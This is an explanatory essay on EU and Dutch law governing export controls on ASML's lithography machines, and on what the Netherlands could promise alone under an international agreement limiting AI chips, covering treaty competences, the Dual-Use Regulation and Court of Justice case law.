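# The Netherlands, EU powers and limits on AI chips: what The Hague can promise alone

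## Dutch chip equipment and the division of power in the EU

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. It is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which chipmakers rely on to produce the processors that train and run the leading AI models. Any international agreement to limit AI chips would therefore involve the Netherlands early on. But the Netherlands is one of 27 member states of the European Union, and the EU holds the power over trade with the rest of the world. A Dutch minister who signed a promise about ASML's machines might be promising something only partly within the Dutch government's power. How much the Dutch government in The Hague could promise alone depends on the machines, the EU treaties and the kind of limit.

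### What ASML makes

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For each layer they coat a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it through a mask (a blueprint of the pattern), and etch away the excess. Then they start again with the next layer. The whole process can take six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025. Lithography is the projection step, and it determines how small the features on the chip can be. The relevant formula is the Rayleigh criterion:

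CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ is a factor that reflects how well engineers have tuned the process. Shorter wavelengths and larger numerical apertures give finer patterns.

Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, with a numerical aperture of 0.33 in the standard model and 0.55 in the newest. Dividing wavelength by numerical aperture gives roughly 143 nanometres for immersion DUV, 41 for standard EUV and 25 for the newest EUV. A standard EUV machine therefore prints features about three and a half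 times finer than an immersion DUV machine with the same process factor, k₁.

Chipmakers can close part of that gap through multiple patterning, which splits one fine pattern over several exposures. This takes more masks and more steps, each of which can introduce errors, but it works well enough that immersion DUV, though older, is not harmless. On the most advanced chips, EUV prints the most intricate layers, while DUV machines of various types still print most of the others. A limit that covered only EUV would leave chipmakers a slower and more expensive way to print fine patterns.

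ASML's monopoly covers EUV only. ASML leads the market for immersion DUV machines, but Nikon, in Japan, also sells them, so a Dutch refusal would matter less there. ASML shipped only 48 EUV and 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, takes months to assemble and costs between $200 million and more than $400 million, according to the Romanian news report *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa* from HotNews.ro. Inspectors would find such machines far easier to count than chips.

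### Why a limit on AI chips would need the Dutch

Most chip factories are outside the Netherlands. Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Their governments could agree to limit production in existing plants without Dutch consent. But they would need Dutch help to stop others from building new leading-edge plants outside the agreement, because those plants require EUV machines from ASML. The same applies to memory, which AI systems need in large amounts alongside their processors. Memory makers bought 46% of ASML's equipment by value in that quarter.

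*Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that AI and other industries would be "severely hindered" without ASML. That seems right about growth in chipmaking capacity, but less so about existing capacity. ASML says about 95% of the machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so if deliveries stopped, today's capacity would last a long time, at least while someone maintained the machines.

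Others besides the Dutch could hold up the supply. ASML can raise output only gradually and depends on the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf to do it, as heise online's *Lithography systems* noted. Dutch cooperation is necessary for a durable limit on AI chips but far from sufficient.

### Who may legislate: exclusive and shared competence

The EU has only the powers ("competences") that its member states have given it by treaty, and the treaties sort these by field. In a field of exclusive competence, only the EU may legislate, unless it empowers a member state to do so or the member state is implementing an EU act. The consolidated Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012) lists five such fields. One is the customs union, so a shop that imports bicycles from Taiwan pays the same duty in Rotterdam as in Antwerp, and the Dutch parliament cannot lower it. Another is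 the common commercial policy, the EU's trade policy towards the rest of the world, which covers exports, including those of ASML's machines.

Under Article 3(2), only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could "affect common rules or alter their scope". The Hague may therefore lack the power to sign a treaty on a subject even though it still has powers over that subject at home.

In a field of shared competence, both the EU and its member states may legislate, but member states may act only to the extent that the EU has not. In transport, for example, the EU has no law on motorway speed limits, so the Dutch government could cut the daytime limit to 100 kilometres an hour in 2020 without EU approval. The EU does have a law on how long lorry drivers may drive, and the Netherlands has to follow it. The internal market is also a shared competence, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024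 law on artificial intelligence, is based mainly on the EU's powers in that field.

Under the treaty, member states lose their freedom to legislate only once the EU has exercised its competence. A proposal still under negotiation does not count, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, tells the public that member states lose that freedom as soon as the EU has proposed a law. Once the EU has acted, a separate protocol to the treaties limits this loss to the elements that the EU's act governs.

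National security is treated separately from this scheme. Article 4(2) of the EU's other founding treaty, the Treaty on European Union (the EU Treaty), says that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". For example, the Dutch national coordinator for counterterrorism sets the country's terrorism threat level, and the EU cannot change it. The clause gives Dutch ministers only limited room to depart from the rules above, even though they defend their controls on chip equipment as security measures. The EU's Court of Justice does not accept that a state escapes EU law merely by invoking security, and it has ruled on exports specifically. Article 4(3) also imposes a duty of sincere cooperation, which obliges member states to refrain from anything that could jeopardise the EU's objectives.

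The decision to license exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, is a national power, but the legal framework around it is European. Liesje Schreinemacher, then minister for foreign trade, described this division to parliament in December 2022, in a letter filed under the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). Dutch ministers do not always mention the European framework. In November 2026 the foreign ministry insisted that export control decisions must remain a national prerogative, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The claim is sound as a reply to Washington, which the ministry was answering, but it would be only about half true as a reply to Brussels, because the ministry's licensing decisions are subject to EU law.

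### How a Dutch position becomes an EU position

Most EU laws start as a proposal from the Commission. In The Hague, officials from the ministries concerned write an assessment of the proposal (a "BNC fiche") that judges, among other things, whether the EU has the power to act. The cabinet adopts the assessment as its opening position and sends it to parliament. A government that wants to shape a text before others settle their positions may also send other governments a non-paper, which is an informal position paper.

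A protocol to the EU treaties leaves parliamentary scrutiny of these matters to the "particular constitutional organisation and practice of each Member State" (European Union, 2020). In the Netherlands, the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, questions ministers in committee before they travel to Brussels, demands letters from them and passes motions. Motions do not legally bind the cabinet, but a minister who declines to carry one out risks losing the confidence of a majority. That risk has grown since February 2026 because the present coalition is a minority cabinet, as NL Times reported; its parties won 66 of the 150 seats at the last election.

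Schreinemacher's letter gives an idea of how much information the house can get this way. On 23 November 2022, a committee asked for an explanation of export policy on chip technology. Eight days later it received a public letter with a confidential annex, in time for two closed briefings. Members had also asked where the Netherlands' international partners stood, but she declined to say.

The minister then takes the Dutch position to the Council, where the governments of the 27 member states vote. The Council decides most legislation, including on trade, by qualified majority. Article 16(4) of the EU Treaty requires 55% of the member states (15) representing 65% of the EU's population. To block a proposal, a group needs at least four states with more than 35% of the population. The Netherlands has about 4%. Together with Germany and France it would have nearly 38%, but it would still need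 a fourth country.

In foreign and security policy, the Council generally needs unanimity, which gives a single government real leverage. For example, Bloomberg's *Dutch Premier Hopes to Prevent More US Export Curbs on ASML* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the EU took two Russian billionaires off its sanctions list in order to renew the measures against thousands of others, after Luxembourg pressed for the removal of one and France for the removal of the other.

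An EU law needs the approval of the European Parliament as well as a majority in the Council. Parliament adopts its own version, negotiators for the two institutions meet with the Commission in closed talks known as trilogues, and both institutions then have to approve the same text. The Dutch cabinet has no seat of its own in those talks, because the member state that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for all 27. The 31 Dutch members of the European Parliament take no instructions from The Hague. By the end of the talks, the Dutch position has gone through two rounds of compromise, first among the member states and then between the Council and Parliament.

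Sometimes the Netherlands acts first and the EU follows. In November 2025 the EU added certain Dutch controls on chip equipment to its common list, so every member state now requires a licence for those machines. ASML reported that this changed nothing for the company, because it already needed a Dutch licence.

Ministers from several cabinets have spoken for the Netherlands on these matters. Mark Rutte was prime minister until July 2024. From January 2022, Schreinemacher handled foreign trade in his cabinet, Micky Adriaansens economic affairs and Alexandra van Huffelen digitalisation, according to the CIA's *Leaders and Cabinet Members* (2022). Under his successor, Dick Schoof, Reinette Klever was responsible for foreign trade until June 2025 and Aukje de Vries from September 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Appointments of ministers and state secretaries* (2025). Rob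 Jetten has led a coalition of the liberal parties D66 and VVD and the Christian Democratic CDA since 23 February 2026. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma handles foreign trade and Tom Berendsen foreign affairs, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *New Minister of Foreign Affairs and Minister of Foreign Trade and Development* (2026). DutchNews' *Rob Jetten's team* (2026) lists Heleen Herbert at economic affairs and Willemijn Aerdts as junior minister for the digital economy.

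### Licence, ban and cap

"Limiting ASML's exports" can mean several things, and they differ in law as much as in effect.

A licence requirement means that the exporter must apply before shipping, and the government decides on each sale individually. According to Schreinemacher's letter, the government considers the product's properties, its possible uses, the end user and the country of use. When Klever extended the Dutch rules to more machines in September 2024, the Government of the Netherlands stressed the case-by-case assessment in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) and added that "this is not an export ban".

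An export ban takes that discretion away for a whole class of machines or a whole destination. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban all sales of ASML's immersion DUV machines to China. A licence requirement can have the same effect in practice. According to Bloomberg, no EUV machine has ever had permission to go to China. But a future minister could end that by granting a single licence, without changing any law, so the difference could matter to a foreign government that wanted a lasting Dutch commitment.

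A quantity cap limits the total number of machines, regardless of buyer, and could apply to those ASML exports or those it builds. An output cap, which limits the number of AI chips produced, would apply to chip factories, few of which are within Dutch reach. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV and 130 immersion DUV machines, planned to increase each by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. If the increases compound, EUV capacity would be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. A cap at the 2026 level would then reduce the total by about 20 EUV machines in 2027 and 45 in 2028.

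All of those machines would have gone to chipmakers outside China, since China gets none. That makes a cap a much stranger request to make of a Dutch minister than a licence requirement. A minister usually refuses a sale because the particular buyer, in its particular country, might put the machine to a dangerous use. Under a cap, the minister would have to refuse buyers whom nobody suspects of that.

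A cap on ASML's machines would also be harder to write. ASML's current standard EUV model processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, and ASML has upgraded machines already in customers' factories to the same specification. A cap that counted machines would miss these gains in capacity. The Dutch licence rules that Klever extended apply to exports outside the EU, but Intel runs EUV machines in Ireland. A cap on exports alone would not cover deliveries within the EU, and extending it to everything ASML builds would restrict trade inside the EU's own market, where different treaty rules apply.

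## What EU trade law leaves to a member state

The EU treaties leave member states almost no power of their own over exports. The Netherlands controls ASML's sales with the EU's permission, and most of the law relevant to a Dutch promise concerns the limits of that permission.

### From the treaty to the export rules

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the common commercial policy an exclusive EU competence (Article 3), so the Netherlands needs the EU's authority to adopt any binding rule within it (Article 2). Article 207 defines that policy to include "export policy", along with tariffs, trade agreements and measures against dumping.

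Under Article 207, the European Parliament and the Council set the common rules by regulation, a form of EU law that applies in every member state without a national statute. Two of these regulations matter for ASML. *Regulation (EU) 2015/479* covers exports of every kind of product. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, covers dual-use items and allows member states to keep national control lists. Parliament and the Council based both on Article 207, so they treated even the control of goods with military uses as part of trade policy.

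Article 207 concerns trade with countries outside the EU, not manufacturing. A Dutch rule on how many machines ASML may build would not be an export rule on its face, though a court would also consider the rule's purpose and effect on trade.

### Free exports and their exceptions

Article 1 of Regulation 2015/479 makes exports to non-EU countries free: no "quantitative restriction" may apply to them unless the regulation allows it.

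The Commission can impose some restrictions for the whole EU, chiefly when an essential product runs short. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2015/479* (2020) records that the Commission required authorisation for exports of certain products in March 2020. This was early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the products were masks and other protective equipment. Such an emergency measure lapses after six weeks unless the Commission follows it up.

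Article 6 contains a second ground, which lawyers drafting a chip agreement would probably find more useful. The Commission may restrict exports to fulfil "international undertakings entered into by the Union or all the Member States". The drafters mainly had raw materials in mind, but the wording is not limited to them. It does exclude an undertaking by the Netherlands alone. Article 8 of the regulation explicitly allows member states themselves to ration exports under existing international commitments, but only to share oil with other countries in a supply emergency. No such article exists for chips or the machines that make them.

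Article 10 gives member states their own exception, which lets them restrict exports on grounds of public morality, public policy or public security, or to protect health and life, national treasures, or industrial and commercial property. Public security is the ground that most clearly fits chip equipment. The exception applies "without prejudice to other Union provisions", so it gives way to more specific EU rules. For dual-use items, those rules are in the Dual-Use Regulation, which is the main basis for Dutch controls on chip equipment. Article 10 still matters because the EU's Court of Justice interpreted public security for exports under the article's predecessor, a 1969 regulation with nearly identical wording.

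### What the Court has made of public security

The leading cases are around thirty years old. The earliest, *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991), concerned a machine for making bubble-memory circuits, an early type of computer data storage. A French company tried to send the machine to Moscow in 1985, and Luxembourg customs seized it in transit because it had no special licence. The European Court of Justice accepted that Luxembourg could demand the licence, since public security covers a state's external as well as its internal security. The court added that confiscation might go too far if returning the machine to France would have been enough.

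Richardt was about goods passing through a member state. The European Court of Justice took up exports directly four years later, in *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995) (case C-70/94). Werner had installed a repair shop with a foundry in Libya between 1979 and 1982, and in 1991 it applied for a licence to send a vacuum-induction oven there. In September 1991 Germany added furnaces and coiling machines bound for Libya to its national list, to keep them out of Libya's missile programme. It refused Werner the licence. A Frankfurt court suspected that the refusal had more to do with Germany's reputation than its security, and asked whether trade policy covered such a measure.

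The European Court of Justice held that a measure that prevents or restricts exports falls within the common commercial policy even if its aims are foreign policy and security. Otherwise each member state could shrink the EU's trade powers by deciding for itself which of its measures counted as trade. National export controls are therefore lawful only with specific EU authorisation.

Germany had also argued that a licence requirement was not a "quantitative restriction". The judges disagreed because a licence system can lead to a prohibition, and they pointed out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade puts export licences and quotas in the same clause. A Dutch government would therefore need a justification for any licence requirement, ban or quota, though all three can in principle be justified.

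The Court accepted Germany's argument that a serious disturbance to a state's foreign relations could affect its security, and held that a licence requirement on this ground was compatible with EU law. Germany therefore kept its export control even though it lost the argument about who held the power, because the EU had delegated that power back to it.

The European Court of Justice decided a second German case the same day, Leifer (C-83/94), published in Latvian as *Krimināllieta pret Pēteru Leiferu un citiem* (1995). It was a criminal prosecution of three men accused of supplying equipment, parts and chemicals to Iraq without licences between 1984 and 1988. The Court confirmed that the EU has exclusive competence over controls on dual-use goods. It then considered proportionality, the principle that a measure may go no further than its purpose requires. Because public security is an exception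 to free exports, member states may rely on it only as far as protecting public security requires. A national court must check whether the measure is suitable and necessary, and whether a less restrictive one would have worked.

The European Court of Justice still gave national authorities a good deal of discretion. When security is at stake, they may require the exporter to prove that the goods are for civilian use. They may also refuse a licence because the goods are objectively suitable for military use, if circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country warrant it. This is probably the most helpful passage in the case law for a Dutch official deciding whether a lithography machine may go to China.

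The exception is narrower when the EU has its own rules for the same danger. This limit affected the United Kingdom in Centro-Com (C-124/95). In 1992 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro but exempted medical supplies. The Italian company Centro-Com then sent 15 consignments of medicines and blood-testing equipment to wholesalers in Montenegro, with approval from Italy and the UN's sanctions committee, according to The Pharma Letter's *Euro court slams UK bank over drugs*. Payment was to come from a Yugoslav account at Barclays in London. After reports that traders were abusing the exemption, the Treasury and the Bank of England decided to release money only for goods shipped from the UK.

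A London court upheld the policy, reasoning that sanctions were not truly trade policy. The appeal judges found it lawful under UK law but thought it might breach the EU's uniform export policy, so they referred that question to the European Court of Justice (Magrath 1994, *Law Report*). The UK lost in *R v HM Treasury and another, ex parte Centro-Com Srl* (1997). The Court held that member states keep their powers in foreign and security policy but must use them in a way that respects the common commercial policy. It found that restricting payment in effect restricted exports, and that the UK had to trust Italy's checks because EU legislation already provided for checks by the exporting state.

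As a result, the more Dutch controls The Hague gets into EU law, the harder it becomes to invoke the general exception for anything beyond them.

The UK had also relied on its obligations to the United Nations. Under EU law, a state may still fulfil treaty obligations that it took on before it joined (or before 1958, for founding members like the Netherlands), but the European Court of Justice confined this exception to measures that the older treaty requires, not those it merely permits. The exception would not cover an agreement on AI chips in any case, because the agreement would be new.

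ASML, or possibly a customer, could invoke these limits in a Dutch court because Regulation 2015/479 applies directly. The Dutch court could refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, as the German and English courts did. The Commission could also sue the Netherlands.

### Why the arms clause is a poor fit

Article 346 of the treaty contains a much wider exemption. It lets a member state take the measures "it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material". The words "it considers" give the state more latitude than the ordinary security exception does. If lithography machines counted as war material, a Dutch government could do a great deal alone.

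EUV machines almost certainly fall outside Article 346. The Council listed the products it covers in 1958, with entries such as artillery, warships and military electronics. The list includes production machinery only if it is designed exclusively for the study, manufacture, testing or control of arms and other purely military equipment. An EUV machine that prints processors for phones and data centres clearly does not fit that description. Article 346 also forbids measures that distort competition in the EU's internal market for products without a specifically military purpose.

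The European Court of Justice has read the arms clause narrowly in procurement cases. In 2008 it ruled that Italy could not use the clause to buy Agusta helicopters for its civilian services without competition just because they might also have a military use. In 2012, in a case about a turntable that the Finnish military had bought for electromagnetic measurements, it ruled that a product with civilian uses qualifies only if it was specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes. A machine that prints chips therefore does not count as war material just because the chips may well end up in weapons. In Leifer the Court did not need to examine the arms clause, because the ordinary exception was enough.

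A less well-known clause, Article 347, requires member states to consult each other about measures that one of them may have to take in a war, under a threat of war, or to carry out obligations accepted "for the purpose of maintaining peace and international security". A Dutch government might argue that an international agreement on AI chips created such an obligation. But the argument is close to circular, because the Netherlands would be citing a promise it had no power to make as the source of that power. The Court has given little guidance. In 1994 Greece closed its border to trade with what is now North Macedonia and the Commission sued, but Greece lifted the embargo and the case ended without a judgment.

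### How far public security stretches

That leaves the ordinary exception, and lawyers disagree about how broad it is. Supporters of a broad reading can point to Werner, where the European Court of Justice agreed with its adviser that it was becoming less and less possible to look at one state's security in isolation from the international community's. On that reading, the Netherlands could restrict an export without fearing an attack on Dutch soil. It would be enough that advanced chips could strengthen a foreign military and upset a balance on which Dutch security depends. Alavi and Khamichonak (2016), in *The EU Export Controls Regime*, describe export control as an important part of the exporting state's security policy, which fits this reading, although the legal power comes from trade policy.

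On the narrow reading, exports are free by default and the state must justify each restriction. Hohmann takes this view in *Freedom of Exporting in Germany*. He accepts export limits only if they are proportionate and protect interests that the law lists, and he wants the authorities to show a concrete danger. His cases include protective vests for Kazakhstan and cables for Iran, which are far more modest goods than lithography machines, but his complaint that courts defer too easily to the export agency would also apply to ASML.

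The dispute over chip equipment depends on three issues, one of which is how remote the harm may be. Germany could show a fairly short chain of steps from Werner's oven to a Libyan missile. The chain from an immersion DUV machine is longer. The machine prints chips, someone builds the chips into a computer, someone trains a model on it, and a military may or may not use the model. Richardt helps the Dutch government because the Court treated machinery for making memory circuits as capable of strategic use. The Court did not say how many steps would make the harm too remote.

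The motive for a control also matters. Dutch ministers have cited military use, Dutch technological leadership and the risk of strategic dependence as reasons for controls. In the 2023 Xella case, Hungary had vetoed a foreign-owned company's purchase of a gravel quarry business. The Court required a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and did not accept the supply of gravel and sand to builders as such an interest. Xella does not settle what a state may do about exports, because it concerned investment within the EU, and chips matter more to a country's security than gravel. But it suggests that keeping a lead over competitors would not be a sufficient reason on its own. The Commission's 2023 economic security strategy treats the leakage of sensitive technology as a security risk, but it cannot change the meaning of the treaty.

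Werner allows a state to prevent a serious disturbance to its foreign relations if that disturbance may affect its security. A Dutch government under American pressure could claim that defying Washington would cause such a disturbance. But that argument would ultimately let a foreign government widen the EU exception by threatening a member state, which the Court is very unlikely to have intended. The Dutch government would have a stronger case if it relied on the military risk of the exports themselves.

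The broad reading seems likely to prevail for individual licences for exports to a country whose military ambitions worry the Dutch government, because Leifer gives the authorities discretion in those cases. The case for it weakens as a measure becomes less tied to a particular destination or user. The judgments include no example of a state limiting a worldwide total by refusing goods to buyers it trusted.

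### Who can conclude an agreement

A treaty promising to maintain a national control would bind future governments, which could otherwise withdraw it. EU law has separate rules about who may conclude such a treaty, even if the control itself is well justified.

Only the EU may conclude an agreement on trade in goods, because trade policy is an exclusive EU competence. Article 3(2) also gives the EU sole power to conclude an agreement outside trade if the agreement could affect common EU rules, if an EU law provides for it, or if the EU needs it to exercise its internal powers. An agreement that fixed which chip machines needed a licence would plausibly affect the Dual-Use Regulation, even if the parties presented it as an arms control treaty.

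Article 218 sets out how the EU concludes an agreement:

1. The Commission recommends negotiations. If the subject is mainly foreign and security policy, the EU's foreign policy chief does so instead.
2. The Council authorises the talks and may give the negotiator instructions. National officials follow the talks in a committee.
3. The Council decides whether to sign, and can apply the agreement provisionally.
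4. The European Parliament gives or refuses its consent, if the agreement covers a field such as trade in which it is a full co-legislator.
5. The Council concludes the agreement.

Any member state, the Council, Parliament or the Commission can ask the Court beforehand whether the agreement is compatible with the treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless its text or the treaties are changed. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, and an agreement that the EU has concluded binds every member state. In principle the EU could therefore commit the Netherlands to limits on ASML's exports even if the Dutch government voted against them, though the other governments seem very unlikely to do this to ASML's home country.

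Member states would generally have a veto if the agreement belonged to foreign and security policy, but the line between that and trade policy is unclear. *Competence Distribution in EU External Relations After ECOWAS* (Hillion and Wessel, 2009) examines a similar dispute over EU support for controls on small arms in West Africa. The Council had treated the support as foreign policy, while the Commission considered it development aid. The Court sided with the Commission, but Hillion and Wessel question in their subtitle whether this brought "clarification or continued fuzziness". A treaty on AI chips would raise the same question about trade and security.

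A chip agreement might combine export limits with matters the EU cannot handle alone, such as duties for national intelligence services. This would usually be a mixed agreement, which both the EU and its member states sign. The EU follows the Article 218 procedure, and each member state ratifies under its own constitution. In the Netherlands, both houses of parliament must normally approve the agreement.

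A single member state can delay a mixed agreement for a long time. In April 2016, 61% of Dutch voters in an advisory referendum rejected one such agreement, the EU's association agreement with Ukraine. The Dutch cabinet ratified it only in 2017, after the other EU leaders agreed to a statement of what the agreement did not give Ukraine. Much of the agreement applied provisionally in the meantime.

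Mixed agreements also cause disputes over who represents Europe. In *Commission of the European Communities v Council of the European Union* (1996), the Commission challenged a decision to let member states vote on a fisheries agreement at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The European Court of Justice annulled the decision. Although the EU and its member states each had powers over part of the agreement, its main subject belonged exclusively to the EU, and an arrangement between the Council and the Commission gave the EU the vote in such cases.

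The Netherlands can sign a treaty on a subject within the EU's exclusive competence if the EU authorises it to. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is open only to states, and parts of it fell within that exclusive competence. In 2014 the Council therefore authorised the member states to ratify it in the EU's interest. An international agreement on chips that admitted only states could follow this model. The Netherlands would then sign in its own name, but would need a decision from Brussels first.

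### Proposing something alone

A government can face legal action well before it signs anything. Sweden and the EU were both parties to the Stockholm Convention, a mixed agreement that restricts long-lasting pollutants. In July 2005 Sweden proposed on its own that the members add PFOS, an industrial chemical used in firefighting foam and chipmaking, to the convention's list of banned substances, and the Commission sued.

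In Commission v Sweden (C-246/07), decided in 2010, the Court found that Sweden had breached the duty of sincere cooperation by proposing on its own that PFOS be listed under the convention. Sweden had a respectable defence, since environmental policy is a shared competence, EU law allowed stricter national rules, and the Council had taken no formal decision against the proposal. But the Court concluded from the records of Council meetings that the member states had a common strategy of not proposing PFOS for the time being, partly because of the cost, and it held that such a strategy needs no particular form. Unlike a ban within Sweden, a listing could have bound the whole EU, and the solo proposal weakened the EU's negotiating position by splitting its representation. The convention's members had already agreed to restrict PFOS by the time of the judgment, but this did not change the outcome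 for Sweden.

The duty is stricter still in an area of exclusive competence, as shown by Commission v Greece (C-45/07), which Greece lost in 2009. In 2005 Greece had asked a committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, to examine checklists for monitoring whether ships and ports complied with security rules. The EU had already put those rules into a regulation. Greece said that it had first tried to raise the idea in an EU committee, and that the Commission, as chair, had refused to discuss it. It also pointed out that the EU was not a member of the organisation and so could not speak there.

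The Court rejected both arguments. It held that even if the Commission had failed to cooperate, Greece would not have been entitled to act alone, and that the member states could still have acted jointly on the EU's behalf. The proposal was unlawful because it started a process that could lead to new international rules affecting the EU's regulation.

The Dutch case is close to the Greek one. The Netherlands is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control regime from which the EU takes much of its common list of dual-use items, but the EU is not. Under the reasoning in Commission v Greece, a Dutch minister who proposed new chip controls there without coordinating first could breach EU law even before any other country agreed to them. The Court has not ruled on Wassenaar, however.

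A non-binding declaration gives The Hague more freedom, because Article 218 applies only to agreements with legal force. The duty of sincere cooperation still applies, as it did to Greece's checklists and Sweden's proposal, which bound no one when their governments put them forward. A Dutch minister could safely declare how the government will use its existing licensing powers. It would be much riskier to declare that the Netherlands will support a worldwide quota while the Council is still working out a common position.

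## How the EU decides which dual-use goods need a licence

The Dual-Use Regulation, which the European Union adopted in May 2021, gives some licensing decisions to Brussels and others to national governments. It is the source of the licensing powers that a Dutch minister could safely make declarations about. ASML's immersion DUV machine illustrates the division, because for years it fell just outside the EU's common list.

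### The common list and the catch-all

Article 3 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation requires a licence for every export of an item in Annex I, the EU's common list of dual-use items. The annex has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and chip-making equipment comes under electronics. Each entry describes a product by its technical properties, so the list doesn't name manufacturers such as ASML. Most entries come from international export control regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists by consensus.

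Wassenaar's entry for lithography machines has two tests. A machine needs a licence if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which covers all EUV machines. Any other machine needs one if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and the entry calculates that size from the Rayleigh criterion with a fixed process factor of 0.35. For immersion DUV the sum is:

0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

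The machine therefore missed the threshold by five nanometres, even though chipmakers can print much finer features with it through multiple patterning.

An unlisted item can normally leave the EU without a licence. Article 4, known as the catch-all, makes exceptions based on how the item may be used. The exporter needs a licence if the national authority tells it that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The same applies if the item may be intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for military goods that were illegally exported from a member state. An exporter that knows of such an intended use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use. Flanders and Wallonia do so, according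 to a European Commission notice (2026).

The catch-all is a poor tool for limiting AI chips. It defines military use as building military goods or running the equipment that makes them, and a factory that makes processors for commercial data centres does neither. Lawyers can also dispute whether the EU's arms embargo on China counts, because the regulation covers only embargoes imposed by the Council, the UN Security Council or the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the China embargo comes from a 1989 political declaration by the EU's heads of government.

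### National lists and how other states can use them

Article 9 gives a member state much more discretion. It may prohibit the export of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this article in June 2023 to put certain chip-making equipment, including some immersion DUV machines, on a national control list.

The Dutch government takes that decision itself, without having to consult anyone beforehand or get anyone's approval. It must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons. The article sets no expiry date. The Court's limits on public security still apply.

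Article 9 lets member states ban exports or require licences, but only for items outside Annex I, the EU's common control list. Once the EU adds a machine to that list, the Netherlands can no longer use Article 9 to ban all exports of it, and it cannot exempt the machine from the licence requirement. It still decides each licence application.

A national list has no automatic effect in other member states, but Article 10 lets them use it. For example, if a Belgian company wants to export an item that is on the Dutch list but not in Annex I, the Belgian authorities can require a licence by informing the company that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. They then decide on the application themselves.

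This works only after the Commission publishes the national list. The European Studies Unit (2023), a research group at the University of Liège, reports that the Commission published its first compilation of such lists on 20 October 2023, almost four months after the Dutch measure. The latest compilation appeared in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

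Article 10 leaves a gap, since an exporter could try to ship through a member state that has not adopted the list. Article 11 partly closes it. The Netherlands may require a licence for a transfer to Belgium if the exporter or the authorities know that the item will go on to a destination outside the EU, if a direct export would have needed a licence, and if nobody will process the item in Belgium first. That would cover a finished lithography machine bound for China, but not one that a chipmaker intends to use in another member state.

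### Who grants the licence

Under Article 12, the authorities of the member state where the exporter is established decide on its licence. For ASML, that is the Dutch government, whose licences are valid throughout the EU. An individual licence covers one end user or consignee and lasts up to two years unless the authorities decide otherwise. A global licence covers a type of product and can include several buyers or countries. Article 12 explicitly mentions global licences with quantity limits, so including one would not be unusual. Such a limit applies only to what one exporter may ship under one licence, which is much narrower than a worldwide cap.

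Article 15 requires the authorities to consider "all relevant considerations" when they decide on a licence, including international obligations and commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that the item will end up with someone else. The list is open-ended, and a Dutch government that had made an international promise about chips could cite it as one consideration among several, but it would still have to assess each application.

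Other member states can sometimes intervene. If the item is in another member state when the exporter applies, for example in a German warehouse, Article 14 generally gives that state ten working days to object, and its objection is binding. This rule does not cover most exports to a short list of close partners. A state where the item is not located can still ask the Netherlands to refuse or withdraw a licence if it fears for its own essential security, but the talks that follow are not binding.

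Under Article 16, a government that refuses a licence must inform the others. If another government receives an application for an essentially identical sale, it must consult the one that refused, but it may still approve the sale if it explains why. Governments refuse fairly few licences. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026) lists 487 refusals across the EU in a single year, and China was the largest destination for dual-use exports, with 25% by value.

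Some listed exports need no decision from a national authority. A standing EU authorisation called EU001 covers most Annex I items when they go to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or the United States. Exporters who meet its conditions generally need no individual licence, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The Dutch authorities may bar a company from using EU001 only if they reasonably suspect that it will not comply with the rules. If ASML shipped a listed machine to Arizona, a Dutch minister would therefore normally have no application to refuse. EU001 does not cover exports to Taiwan or South Korea, ASML's two largest markets.

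While a machine is only on the Dutch list, The Hague can demand a licence for every destination outside the EU. When the machine moves to Annex I, all 27 member states control it, but the Netherlands loses some of its say over sales to the EU's closest partners, so it can promise less about those sales on its own.

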